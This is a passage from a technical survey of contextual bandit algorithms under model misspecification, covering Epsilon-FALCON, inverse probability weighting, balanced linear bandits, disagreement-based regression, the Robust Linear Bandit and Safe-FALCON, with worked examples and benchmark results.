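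This limit is closely related to the one for uniform errors. If a model is exact for the best action and within ε elsewhere, then ρ is at most ε/Δ, so ρ is below 1/√d whenever ε is below Δ/√d. Zhang and colleagues also allow changing contexts and an error on the best action, while Liu, Yin and Wang allow larger errors on bad actions.

If we extend the second condition to contexts, the step-function example fails it too. The model would have to be exact for the best action in every context, so action 1's line would have to be flat at 1 to match its rewards above x = 0.5. Below 0.5, the line would be off by 1, but action 1 is only 0.5 worse than the best action there, so ρ = 2.

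### Fits that are right whatever the data

*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) places no limit on the size of the model's error. It examines whether the fitted model would choose the best action no matter how often the learner had taken each action. If so, changes in the data can't lead the model to choose a worse one.

Their simplest example has two actions, each with one feature. The first action has feature value 3 and mean reward 20, and the second has feature value 1 and mean reward 3. A linear model with parameter θ predicts rewards of 3θ and θ. Data on the first action alone give θ = 20/3, or about 6.7, and data on the second alone give θ = 3. Without noise, least squares on any mixture gives a value between these two. All such values are positive, so the model always correctly ranks the first action higher.

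If the second action's reward is 18 instead of 3, the mixtures lie between 6.7 and 18, and the ranking is still correct. The uniform error is now 8.5 and the gap is 2, so neither of the previous conditions holds. The same calculation explains why OFUL fails on the two-action problem of Ghosh and colleagues, where every mixture gives a negative θ, so the model always ranks the worse action, which has the smaller feature, above the better one.

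Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, for a linear model with d features, checking a finite number of fits is enough to show that every weighted least-squares fit ranks the best action first. There is one fit to check for each set of d actions whose feature vectors are linearly independent, and it matches those d rewards exactly. Any weighted least-squares fit is an average of these exact fits, so if they all rank the best action first, it does too. With contexts, the sets consist of d context-action pairs, and each exact fit must rank the best action first in every context.

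If the true rewards pass this test with some margin, both LinUCB and ε-greedy with an exploration rate of 1/√t have regret of order √T without any changes to the algorithms. The margin ensures that noise in the average rewards eventually stops affecting the ranking.

The theorem covers a finite number of contexts, so we test the step-function example with x restricted to 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Action 1's mean rewards are then 0, 0, 1 and 1. Any two observations of action 2 give the correct flat line at 0.5, so only action 1's line can vary.

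| Contexts that determine action 1's line | Line | Crosses 0.5 at | Contexts with the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0 | never | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 2x − 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.25x − 0.125 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 5x − 2 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 2x − 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 1 | never | 0.1 and 0.4 |

Four of the six lines give a wrong choice somewhere, so the example fails the test. The last row corresponds to the data that the optimal policy collects.

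Milder misspecification can pass the test. If action 1's mean rewards in the four contexts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, no straight line fits all four points, but the six lines through pairs of points all cross 0.5 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. If the last reward is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the test fails again. The line through the last two points is so flat that it crosses 0.5 at x = 0.3, so a learner that fits this line wrongly takes action 1 at x = 0.4. A reward that levels off where an action is at its best can therefore cause wrong choices in other contexts.

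A practitioner can't run the test directly because it requires the true mean rewards. The number of sets also grows quickly, reaching up to 17 trillion for 100 context-action pairs with 10 features. The condition is stricter than necessary for a learner that controls its own data. In the step-function example, choosing actions at random gives the right policy, but the example still fails the condition because other ways of choosing actions would give a wrong one.

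### A linear demand curve in pricing

In pricing, a learner can succeed with a wrong model by controlling its data. A seller sets a price p, and expected demand at that price follows an unknown curve, λ(p). The reward is revenue, p·λ(p). Besbes and Zeevi (2015), in *On the (Surprising) Sufficiency of Linear Models for Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning*, study a seller who assumes the curve is a straight line.

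The seller charges one price for a while and then a slightly different one, draws a line through the average demand at the two prices, and moves to the price that would maximise revenue if demand followed that line. The seller then repeats this, each time with longer stages and a smaller price difference. Besbes and Zeevi prove that, under fairly general conditions on the demand curve, prices converge to the optimal price and the total revenue lost is of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

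The method works because the optimal price satisfies λ(p) + p·λ′(p) = 0, which involves only the level and slope of demand at that price. A line through two nearby points gets both nearly right, even if it is badly wrong at distant prices. Ignoring noise and the small difference between the two prices, the seller moves from p to

p/2 − λ(p) / (2λ′(p))

For the demand curve λ(p) = e^(−p), the next price is (p + 1)/2, and the optimal price is 1. A seller who starts at 3 moves to 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, halving the distance to the optimum each time. For other curves, each step multiplies a small distance from the optimum by λλ″/(2λ′²), so prices that start near the optimum converge to it if this factor is between −1 and 1.

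The result depends on using recent, local data. If the seller drew one line through the demands at prices of 0.5 and 3 and never updated it, the chosen price would be 1.61, and revenue would be about 13% below the maximum. Refitting to the current policy's data improves the policy in the pricing example. In the step-function example, the line is also accurate where the learner collects its data, but the learner uses it to choose actions in contexts far from those data.

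### Benchmark tests

None of these theorems shows how often real problems are benign. Some evidence comes from experiments that turn classification datasets into bandit problems. The learner sees an example's features, chooses a label, and finds out only whether that label is right. Since the dataset contains the right answers, researchers can calculate the reward any other choice would have received.

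Foster, Agarwal and colleagues used this method in 2018 to test RegCB, a version of LinUCB for general model classes. RegCB considers all models whose squared error on past data is close to the smallest possible, and takes the action with the highest prediction under any of them. To find an action's highest prediction, it adds an artificial example with a reward of 2, which is above the possible range, and raises the example's weight until the fit to the real data worsens by a set amount. The test data included eight standard classification datasets and two collections of rated search results. In nearly all cases, RegCB matched or beat agnostic algorithms and other algorithms that rely on realizability.

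*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compared methods on a much larger collection: 525 datasets with one right label per example, five with several right labels and three with graded rewards. The data included medical records, gene expression and text. All methods used linear models or linear policies. The probability that a label is right is rarely an exactly linear function of the features, so realizability almost certainly fails on most of these datasets.

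The main competitors were:

- RegCB;
- Greedy, which always takes the action with the highest prediction;
- Cover-NU, adapted from an agnostic algorithm, which trains several policies to differ from one another and explores only the actions they choose;
- bagging, which approximates Thompson sampling with models fitted to resampled data;
- ε-greedy.

Each entry in the table is the number of datasets on which the row's method did significantly better than the column's, minus the number on which it did significantly worse. The table covers 330 datasets that Bietti and colleagues had not used to choose the settings, although they optimised the learning rate throughout.

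| | RegCB | Greedy | Cover-NU | Bagging | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | – | 7 | 26 | 49 | 68 |
| Greedy | −7 | – | 10 | 50 | 54 |
| Cover-NU | −26 | −10 | – | 22 | 57 |

In Bietti and colleagues' comparison, RegCB performed best and Greedy was a close second, although Greedy never explores on purpose. They suggest that the variety of contexts may lead it to try enough different actions anyway. The differences were small on the datasets with graded rewards. On the Yahoo search data, for example, average rewards ranged from 0.402 for ε-greedy to 0.408 for RegCB.

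The ranking changed when Bietti and colleagues chose the best settings for each dataset separately. Cover-NU then beat RegCB by a net 37 datasets out of 530 and Greedy by a net 93, though it also had the most settings to tune. RegCB and Greedy did clearly worse than Cover-NU on some datasets, and Bietti and colleagues suggest that failed modelling assumptions may be the reason.

Greedy did significantly better on 136 datasets, and worse on 42, when rewards were recorded as 1 and 0 rather than 0 and −1. This shift doesn't change which action is best or, if the model has an intercept, how well a linear function can fit the rewards, so it probably matters mainly in the early rounds. Among datasets with more than 10,000 examples, Greedy did significantly better on only 19 and worse on 12.

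The comparison is good evidence that regression-based methods can do well without realizability, but it doesn't measure all the loss that misspecification causes. Every method used linear models or policies, so a loss they all shared would not show up. Classification also makes the gap conditions easier to satisfy, because if the features nearly determine the label, the right action's mean reward is close to 1 and every other action's is close to 0.

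The runs were short as well. Only 64 of the datasets had more than 10,000 examples, and each example provided one round. In the regret bound for linear models, misspecification adds more regret than learning does only after d/ε² rounds, or 40,000 rounds with 100 features and ε = 0.05. Bietti and colleagues also shuffled each dataset, which removes any drift in the contexts over time.

The bake-off predates SquareCB and FALCON. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested SquareCB on a simplified version of the same benchmark with more than 500 datasets, but the problem of short runs remains.

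Zhang and colleagues ran a longer test of a million rounds on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. In each round, the learner chose between one cat picture and one dog picture and earned a reward of 1 for choosing the cat. A pretrained image network supplied 512 features per picture, so Δ/√d was about 0.044. To control the misspecification, they fitted a linear model to all the pictures and kept only those whose label it predicted to within ε. Setting ε to 0.01 left 3,791 pictures, and setting it to 0.1 left 6,430.

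At ε = 0.01, DS-OFUL with Γ = 0.05 eventually did better than OFUL. SupLinUCB's regret was much higher but stopped growing, and it also stopped growing at ε = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues had to discard about three quarters of the pictures to reach even that level of accuracy. At ε = 0.5, they kept 20,827 pictures, and the linear model still scored every cat above every dog, so its induced policy would have made no mistakes. DS-OFUL still did worse than at the smaller errors, whatever the value of Γ.

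## Can a different regression keep the update sound?

In the step-function example, a good policy leads to a bad fit at the next update because least squares weights each context by how often the learner took the action there. A different regression can reduce this effect. The learner can base the fit on data from random choices, reweight its observations to correct for how often it chose each action, or replace total squared error with another criterion. Some of these methods limit regret, while others protect only the accuracy of the estimates.

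### Epsilon-FALCON ties the fit to random data

Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed Epsilon-FALCON to keep every update close to one fixed target, the best model in F when the learner chooses actions uniformly at random. The mean squared error of this target model is U. The algorithm keeps FALCON's doubling epochs and inverse gap weighting, but it spends a share s of each epoch choosing actions at random. At the end of epoch m, it solves a constrained problem:

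minimise Σ (f(x, a) − r)² over the other rounds of the epoch

subject to Σ (f(x, a) − r)² over the random rounds ≤ the smallest value this sum can take + C d log(12m²/δ)

Here d is the number of coefficients and C is a constant. The allowance on the right-hand side grows only with the logarithm of m, while the number of random rounds doubles each epoch. The models that satisfy the constraint therefore get closer to the target.

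Suppose the allowance is 20 and the other rounds in the step-function example come from the optimal policy, so that ordinary least squares would give a flat line at 1 for action 1. With fewer than 46 random observations of action 1, the flat line still satisfies the constraint. With 316, the constrained line crosses 0.5 at x = 0.29, and with about 8,900 it crosses at x = 0.47, close to the correct x = 0.5. The constraint works like extra weight on the random rounds. For a convex class, Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that a routine for weighted regression is enough to solve the problem.

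Leaving out constants, they prove that regret is at most of order

√( KTd log(log T / δ) ) + KT √( U / √s ) + sT

The first term is FALCON's regret under realizability, the middle term is the regret due to misspecification, and the last is the regret from the random rounds. The middle term falls slowly as s rises. The last two terms balance when s is about K^{4/5}U^{2/5}, and each is then K^{4/5}U^{2/5}·T.

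In their later paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give this overhead as K^{2/5}ε^{4/5}·T, where ε is an average error over contexts, like ε_T, but for the target model. Since ε² is at most K·U, this form is never larger than the other.

The overhead per round is (Kε²)^(2/5), whereas the best bounds for general classes with K actions are of order ε√K per round, or (Kε²)^(1/2). With 10 actions and ε = 0.01, these are 0.063 and 0.032. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the difference to the uniform sampling. Their Safe-FALCON achieves the smaller rate without reserving rounds for uniform sampling.

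Epsilon-FALCON can do much better than its bound. In the step-function example, choosing s by the bound gives s = 0.435. The bound is then vacuous, because its two misspecification terms add up to 0.87 per round and no policy can lose more than 0.5. But the target model induces the optimal policy here, so for any fixed s, regret tends to zero in the rounds where the action isn't chosen at random. Random choice loses 0.25 per round, so the long-run average loss is 0.25s per round. With s = 0.05, this is 0.0125, less than a third of the 0.041 per round that a learner loses when it pools all its data.

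The method requires a convex model class. Otherwise, two very different models can fit the random data equally well. If F contains only the constants 0 and 1 and the true reward is 0.5, both constants have a squared error of 0.25, so the constraint can't keep the learner from switching between them. The learner also has to choose s, and must know the misspecification up to a constant factor to get the bound in terms of ε. If s stays fixed, the random rounds add regret proportional to T even when realizability holds.

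### Weighting by the inverse of the probability

A learner can also aim for the uniform-choice fit without reserving any rounds, provided it knows how likely it was to take each action. Inverse probability weighting divides each observation by the probability p(a | x) of the action taken. For a linear model, the equation that determines the fit for action a becomes

E[ (1{a_t = a} / p(a | x)) · φ(x) · (r − f(x, a)) ] = E_x[ φ(x) · (f*(x, a) − f(x, a)) ]

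The left side averages over rounds in which the learner took action a, which happens with probability p(a | x), so the probability cancels. The right side does not depend on the policy. If the learner takes action 1 in 10% of rounds below x = 0.5 and in all rounds above, each observation of action 1 below 0.5 counts ten times, and the line returns to 1.5x − 0.25. If the learner never takes action 1 below 0.5, there are no observations of it there to reweight.

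Weighting by inverse probability increases variance. An observation with probability p has a squared weight of 1/p², so it contributes p · 1/p² = 1/p to the variance on average. Suppose a learner estimates one action's mean reward, taking the action with probability 0.99 in half the contexts and 0.01 in the other half. The weighted estimate's variance factor is the average of 1/p, which is 50.5, compared with 2 for an unweighted average. The weighted estimate therefore needs about 25 times as much data for the same precision.

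Under FALCON's schedule, this problem gets worse over time. With three actions and γ at 1,000, an action with a predicted gap of 0.3 has probability 1/303, so its observations have a weight of 303. Both γ and the weights grow like the square root of the number of rounds n, so the squared error of a weighted fit may shrink like 1/√n instead of 1/n.

A common compromise is to cap the weights by using 1/max(p, c) for some floor c. Capping brings back part of the bias. Suppose c = 0.1 and the learner takes action 1 in only 1% of rounds below x = 0.5. Those observations get a weight of 10 instead of 100, so the region below 0.5 has a tenth of its proper influence. The fitted line is then the same as for unweighted data with 10% exploration, and its induced policy earns 0.647 instead of 0.75.

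Even perfect weighting only determines which model the regression estimates, and that model may be a poor one to act on. In Guo and Xu's example with contexts −4 and 1, the policy induced by the uniform-choice fit earns no more than random choice.

### Balanced linear bandits

*Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits* (Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) builds these weights into linear Thompson sampling (as BLTS) and LinUCB (as BLUCB), with a floor on the probabilities. Thompson sampling chooses at random, so BLTS can estimate its action probabilities by simulation. It repeatedly draws coefficients from the distributions it held at randomly selected earlier times and counts how often each action comes out best. LinUCB always takes the action with the highest score, so its true probabilities are 0 or 1. BLUCB instead fits a logistic regression that predicts the action from the context, treating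 the order in which contexts arrive as random.

Dimakopoulou and colleagues tested the algorithms on a problem with three actions and two normally distributed context variables. The first action's mean reward is a bowl-shaped quadratic function with its lowest point at (−1, −1), the second's is the same bowl upside down, and the third's is constant. The learner starts with 50 observations, all from contexts near (−1, −1), where the upside-down bowl looks best. It must discover that the upright bowl is better in most other contexts. They ran each algorithm with the correct quadratic terms and with linear terms only. The table gives the share of simulations in which each algorithm found, within 10,000 rounds, the best assignment its model allowed.

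| Algorithm | Correct model | Linear terms only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Thompson sampling | 84% | 39% |
| BLTS | 92% | 58% |
| LinUCB | 51% | 29% |
| BLUCB | 79% | 30% |

Under misspecification, weighting helped Thompson sampling considerably but barely helped LinUCB. BLTS occasionally took the neglected action in new contexts, and the weights gave those few observations more influence on the regression. BLUCB had too few such observations for weighting to make much difference.

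BLTS also had the best results on 300 classification datasets turned into bandit problems, ahead of BLUCB, both unweighted algorithms and an agnostic algorithm. However, 210 of the datasets had at most 1,000 examples. The balanced algorithms also had an extra setting, the floor, which Dimakopoulou and colleagues tuned over four values. Part of the gain may come from more exploration, since they note that weighting lowers the estimated precision and so makes the algorithms explore for longer.

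The regret bounds for the balanced algorithms assume that rewards are linear. For BLUCB, the bound is of order √(dKT) up to logarithmic factors, which is the rate expected without weights when each action has its own coefficients. In theory, balancing therefore worsens the regret guarantee little when the model is right, but no theorem shows that it limits regret when the model is wrong.

### Confidence intervals after the experiment

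Researchers who run an adaptive trial often want to estimate an effect afterwards, as well as earn reward during the trial. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Guo and Xu develop a weighted estimator for this purpose that does not require a correct reward model. For action a, it finds the θ that solves

(1/T) Σ_t (1{a_t = a} / p_t(a | x_t)) · g(x_t, r_t; θ) ≈ 0

where p_t is the policy in round t and the function g defines what the researcher wants to estimate. Setting g = x(r − x·θ) gives the best linear fit. Another choice gives the average reward that a different policy would have earned.

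A third choice of g corrects for noise in the observed contexts, which inflates xxᵀ and flattens the fitted slope. If the noise has known covariance Σ_e, setting g = xr − (xxᵀ − Σ_e)θ subtracts this inflation and recovers the coefficients for the true context.

The cancellation of p_t ensures that the estimate converges to the right value. A valid confidence interval also requires its variance to settle down, and the variance depends on 1/p_t. Guo and Xu therefore require a fixed sequence r_{a,t} and a fixed function ρ such that

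r_{a,t} / p_t(a | x) − ρ(a, x) → 0

on average over contexts and repetitions of the experiment. The sequence r_{a,t} lets the learner take an action less and less often, as long as the decline is predictable. The condition fails for the clipped LinUCB runs that end in opposite policies. At x = −4, 1/p_t for the better action is about 1 in some runs and 100 in others, so no single ρ describes both. Guo and Xu's September 2025 version relied on plain convergence of the action probabilities, without a separate rate for each action.

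Under this condition and standard regularity assumptions, the estimation error is approximately normal, and the data give a consistent estimate of its variance. The theorem allows action probabilities to fall as t^{−α} for any α below 1, but confidence intervals narrow more slowly when the probabilities fall faster. Halving an interval's width takes four times as many rounds with a fixed minimum probability, and 16 times as many if the action's probability falls as 1/√t.

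### Why softmax can settle where argmax may not

Whether the condition holds depends on how the learner turns predictions into actions. Under LinUCB, a tiny change in the coefficients can move an action's probability from 0 to 1. A softmax rule changes the probabilities gradually:

p(a | x) is proportional to exp( θ̂_a·x / temperature )

At a high temperature, the probabilities are nearly equal. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule approaches argmax.

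The current coefficients determine the action probabilities, which affect the data used to fit the next coefficients. If the temperature is high enough, two different sets of coefficients give similar probabilities, so refitting brings the two sets closer together. Repeated refitting then converges to a single limit, whatever happened in the early rounds. Guo and Xu prove this for ridge regression on pooled data and for coefficients updated by stochastic gradient descent, provided every action keeps a fixed minimum probability.

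The example with contexts −4 and 1 shows the effect of temperature. Let D be the slope for the better action minus the slope for the worse one. With unlimited data and a temperature of 0.1, two values of D sustain themselves, about 0.52 and −0.20, so early noise can still determine the outcome. With a temperature of 1, only D = −0.08 remains, but the rule is stable here largely because it makes so little use of its predictions. The learner takes the better action 58% of the time at x = −4 and 48% at x = 1, and it earns 0.304 per round, barely more than the 0.292 from random choice.

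The theorem's condition is much stricter than this. With reward noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a minimum probability of 0.05, its sufficient condition for the example is a temperature of about 20,000, which makes the policy practically random. The theorem shows that smoothness can produce stability, but it isn't useful for choosing the temperature.

Algorithms that ignore the context are another stable choice. Guo and Xu prove that ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling meet the condition when they use only each action's average reward, provided one action is best on average and exploration declines slowly enough. Such an algorithm can have small regret relative to the best single action, but it misses any reward it could have gained by using the context.

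Guo and Xu tested 95% confidence intervals in five simulated environments with 2,500 runs each. Three had noisy contexts, one had polynomial rewards, and one had rewards from a neural network. With random choice and with two softmax rules (temperature 1, minimum probability 0.05), the intervals for the best linear fit contained the true value in 93% to 95% of runs in every environment. With an ε-greedy rule that ignored the context and had a minimum probability of 1/√(t + 1), the intervals were slightly too narrow in two environments and too wide in one.

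They also built a simulation from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial that could send people activity suggestions at up to five times a day. The effect of interest was how a person's accumulated burden from recent suggestions changes the benefit of another one. The learner saw only a noisy measure of that burden. After 10,000 rounds, coverage over 2,000 runs was as follows:

| Rule that collected the data | Coverage of 95% intervals |
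|---|---|
| Random choice | 94.6% |
| Softmax with ridge regression | 94.6% |
| ε-greedy, ignoring the context | 94.7% |
| Softmax with stochastic gradient descent | 95.1% |

Coverage stayed between 94.7% and 95.6% when they raised the variance of the measurement error from 0.1 to 0.5, though the intervals became wider.

The contexts are real, but the rewards come from a linear model fitted to the trial. The simulation also draws each context independently, so sending a suggestion doesn't increase the burden in later rounds as it would for a real person. The results support the method under measurement error, but they don't show how it performs when actions affect later contexts.

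This approach protects later inference but reduces reward. With two actions and a minimum probability of 0.05, the learner takes the worse action in at least 5% of rounds, however long it runs. Guo and Xu respond that the usual reason for reducing exploration is weaker under misspecification, because exploring less no longer guarantees that the policy approaches the optimal one. They add that adaptive health programmes often reserve a fixed share of users for exploration anyway.

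### Least squares can amplify a small error

Weighting works when the learner knows which distribution it needs to fit well. In a bandit, the next policy depends on the fit, so the learner doesn't know in advance which actions will matter. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies regression for this case. The model is trained on one distribution and evaluated on a second, unknown one, in which any example may be up to C times as common. When the policy changes, C is the largest ratio of an action's new probability to its old one.

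If some model in F has uniform error ε, its mean squared error is at most ε² on both distributions. Even with unlimited data, least squares may still choose a model whose squared error on the new distribution is about C·ε².

Suppose ε = 0.05, C = 25, and F contains two models. The good model is off by 0.05 everywhere. The bad model is exactly right on 96% of the training distribution and off by just under 0.25 on the other 4%. Least squares picks the bad model because its mean squared error is slightly below the good model's 0.0025. If the new policy leads only to cases from the 4%, the typical error is just under 0.25 instead of 0.05.

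Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares models in pairs and counts only the examples on which the two predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. It chooses the f that minimises

max over g in F of (1/n) Σ 1{ |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ } · [ (f(x) − r)² − (g(x) − r)² ]

where x stands for the context and action together.

With τ = 3ε = 0.15 in the example, the 96% drop out because the two models differ by only about 0.05 there. On the remaining 4%, the bad model is clearly worse, so the good model is selected. The bad model was selected under least squares because its many small advantages outweighed a few large errors, and the threshold removes those small advantages.

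The same reasoning applies to larger classes. Let f̄ be the model that is within ε everywhere. Wherever another model differs from f̄ by at least 2ε, its own error must be at least as large as f̄'s. On the examples that count, no model can therefore beat f̄ except through noise. Amortila and colleagues prove that with τ = 3ε, the mean squared error on the new distribution is at most

17ε² + a term of order C log(|F|/δ)/n

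The factor C now multiplies only the term that vanishes with more data. In the example, the bound guarantees a typical error of 0.21 in the limit, compared with 0.25 for least squares. Because of the constant 17, the guarantee improves on C·ε² only when C exceeds 17, though the method itself may do better, as it does here.

The bound also relies on large samples. The proof shows that errors above 4ε become rare on the training distribution as the sample grows. With 1,000 models, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 1.5 million observations to guarantee that such errors affect at most 1% of that distribution.

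Amortila and colleagues also use the method for reinforcement learning, inside an algorithm that acts on the most optimistic model it hasn't yet ruled out. A contextual bandit with independent contexts is a simple case of their setting. Uniform choice takes every action with probability 1/K, so the quantity that plays the role of C is at most K. Their theorem then gives regret of order

εT + √( KT log(T|F|/δ) log T )

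The misspecification term has no factor of √K, unlike the ε√K·T term in Foster and Rakhlin's bound for the same uniform error. With 100 actions and ε = 0.01, this reduces the term from 0.1 per round to 0.01, ignoring constants. The bound is consistent with the hidden-action lower bound because its second term accounts for the regret from trying every action.

For now, the result is theoretical, because nobody has an efficient way to compute the fit. The threshold makes the objective discontinuous, and Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable. Their theorem covers finite classes and requires τ to be at least 3ε, although a variant chooses τ from the data.

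The theorem also requires a small uniform error. If F is accurate only on average over the training data, the paper shows that no method that must return a member of F can avoid amplification. The theorem is not useful for the step-function example because the uniform error there is 0.5. This makes 17ε² equal to 4.25, while rewards and sensible predictions never differ by more than 1.

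## Can the learner detect the damage and go back to an earlier policy?

A learner can also keep ordinary least squares and check whether the model is failing while it runs. The Robust Linear Bandit of Ghosh and colleagues tests at the start whether a linear fit to some actions predicts the reward of another. If it doesn't, the learner ignores the features from then on. Safe-FALCON, from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, records how much reward each past policy earned. If the learner's total reward falls too far below what the best of those policies would have earned, the learner returns to that policy permanently.

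### A single test at the start

The Robust Linear Bandit is for problems with a fixed set of K actions, each with d known features. Under a linear model, the mean rewards of d actions with linearly independent features determine all the coefficients, and so the reward of every other action. The algorithm checks one such prediction:

1. It takes each of d + 1 actions k times.
2. It fits a ridge regression to the rewards of the first d actions and computes a confidence interval for the predicted reward of the last one.
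3. It computes a second interval from the last action's own rewards.
4. If the two intervals overlap, it runs OFUL for all remaining rounds. Otherwise it runs UCB, which estimates each action's reward separately.

This test works on the two-action problem in which OFUL gets stuck. The features are 1 and 2, and the mean rewards are −0.6 and −0.4. A linear model fitted to the first action's rewards has a coefficient of −0.6, so it predicts a reward of −1.2 for the second action, 0.8 below the true mean. With enough samples the intervals separate, and the learner switches to UCB, which finds the better action.

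Ghosh and colleagues prove that when rewards are exactly linear, expected regret is close to OFUL's plus the regret from the (d + 1)k sampling rounds. For non-linear rewards, they assume that the deviation is widespread, meaning that a linear prediction from d actions to one more is off by at least l, with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of actions. Regret is then of order √(KT), as for UCB, plus a term proportional to (δ₂ + β)T for the cases in which the test wrongly accepts the linear model, where δ₂ is the chance that noise hides the deviation. More samples make δ₂ exponentially small but don't reduce β, so the bound still grows in proportion to T unless β is zero. The number of samples per action must grow slightly faster than 1/l², so detecting a deviation half as large takes slightly more than four times as many samples.

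The test can detect deviations that affect most actions, such as those from noisy features, but it usually misses a deviation that affects only one or a few. If there are 20 features and one of 1,000 actions deviates, a random sample of 21 actions includes that action only 2.1% of the time. Otherwise, the learner commits to OFUL, which may then have regret proportional to T.

The test also rejects models that would have done no harm. In Banerjee and Gopalan's example, two actions have features 3 and 1 and mean rewards 20 and 18. A linear model fitted to the first action's rewards predicts 6.7 for the second, so the test rejects the linear model, even though every least-squares fit ranks the better action first. With hundreds of actions, giving up a useful model slows learning considerably because UCB has to learn about each action separately.

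### Results on synthetic and Yahoo! data

In the synthetic experiment, Ghosh and colleagues used 1,000 actions, 20 features and k = 50, so sampling took 1,050 rounds. After that, the algorithm's regret followed OFUL's when rewards were linear and UCB's when they were not. They report an error rate of 0.0001 in both cases, although 1,000 runs are too few to measure a rate that low. The non-linear case was also easy, because every action's reward deviated from the linear model by more than 2, while the noise parameter was 0.1.

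The second experiment used the clustered Yahoo! search ratings, for which UCB is the right choice. The outcome depended on k:

| Actions | Samples per tested action (k) | Rounds spent sampling | Algorithm chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 510 | OFUL |
| 500 | 70 | 3,570 | UCB |
| 800 | 10 | 510 | OFUL |
| 800 | 50 | 2,550 | UCB |

With k = 10, the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, and the learner then had the same high regret as OFUL. With k = 70, it chose correctly but had high regret for the first 3,570 rounds. The right k depends on the size of the deviation, which is unknown in advance.

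A test at the start also can't show what later model updates will do. In the step-function example, the damage begins only after the first good fits, so a learner has to keep monitoring to notice it.

### How Safe-FALCON monitors its reward

Safe-FALCON runs FALCON with doubling epochs and a slightly smaller γ. At the end of each epoch m, it computes a lower bound on the expected reward of the policy it has just used:

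average reward in the epoch − √( ln(m²/δ′) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of rounds in the epoch and δ′ is 1/13 of the permitted failure probability δ. For example, if the first epoch has two rounds, epoch 14 has 8,192. With an average reward of 0.70 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.026, so the lower bound is 0.674. The algorithm stores the highest lower bound so far, l, and the policy that achieved it. This policy consists of the fitted model and its epoch's γ, so it includes that epoch's exploration.

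During each later epoch, the algorithm compares its total reward since the first round with a threshold. It does this after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds of the epoch, and once more at the end. Apart from a small constant for the first epoch, the threshold at round t is

L_t = t·l − noise allowance − 20.3 Σ √(Kξ)

The noise allowance is of order √t, up to logarithmic factors. The sum runs over the rounds so far, and ξ bounds the estimation error of the model used in each round. If the total reward drops below L_t, the algorithm stops updating its model and, in every remaining round, uses the policy with the highest lower bound.

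The last term is FALCON's regret bound. Its expected regret per round is at most 7.15K/γ while its guarantee holds, which equals about 20.3√(Kξ) when γ = √(K/(8ξ)). The alarm therefore goes off when the learner has earned less reward than FALCON could have earned if its guarantee held.

### Why the regret stays bounded

The proof depends on the epoch in which FALCON's guarantee stops holding, which comes soon after the estimation error ξ falls below the squared misspecification B. The learner isn't given B, so it can't calculate in advance when this happens.

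With high probability, there is no false alarm while the guarantee holds. The optimal policy earns at least l per round on average, because l is a lower bound on the reward of a policy that the learner has used. FALCON's total reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most its regret bound plus noise, and L_t allows for both. Under realizability, the guarantee always holds, so Safe-FALCON keeps updating its model and has the same order of regret as FALCON+.

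By the time the guarantee stops holding, the learner has already recorded a good policy. In the last guaranteed epoch, regret per round is at most about 20.3√(Kξ), and ξ has fallen to about the size of B. The recorded lower bound for that epoch is therefore within order √(KB) of the optimal reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues bound the difference by 20.3√(KB) + √(2B). They take ξ from the last guaranteed epoch, but the algorithm sets that epoch's γ from the previous one, which is half as long. If ξ falls like 1/n, the constant should be about 29 instead of 20.3, but the order of the bound is the same.

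After the guarantee lapses, the model may become much worse without setting off the alarm, but the regret this can cause is limited. The value of l never decreases, so it stays within order √(KB) of the optimal reward. As long as the total reward is above L_t, total regret is therefore at most of order √(KB)·t plus FALCON's usual regret. Regret may exceed this bound between checks, but the epoch's expected regret can at most roughly double before the next check, because the learner uses one policy throughout an epoch and each gap between checks is at most about as long as the part of the epoch already played.

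Once the alarm sounds, the learner returns to a policy whose lower bound is at least as high as that of the last guaranteed epoch. Its regret in each remaining round is again of order √(KB). Adding up these parts gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order

√(KB) · T + √K Σ_t √ξ_t

where ξ_t is the estimation error bound for round t. For a finite class, the second term is of order √(KT log|F|) up to smaller factors, as under realizability. The first term matches the lower bound for learners that choose actions through models in F. Safe-FALCON achieves this with ordinary offline regression and, unlike Epsilon-FALCON, without knowing the size of the misspecification.

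The constants are large, however. With 10 actions and a typical model error √B of 0.01, √(KB) is 0.032 per round, but 20.3√(KB) is 0.64, which guarantees little if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### The step-function simulation

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran Safe-FALCON 50 times on the step-function problem. They added a second check, which compares the average reward in only the current epoch with l, minus similar allowances. This check is more sensitive because the total reward also includes the good epochs before a bad one. If the learner loses 0.25 per round throughout an epoch, its average reward since the first round falls by only about 0.125, because the earlier epochs together are about as long as the current one.

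The alarm went off sometime after epoch 12, which ended at round 8,191. Each run then kept one policy, with constant regret per round. Average regret didn't rise in later epochs, whereas under FALCON+ it did. But FALCON's guarantee had lapsed at round 255, so the learner ran without it for at least 7,900 rounds before the alarm.

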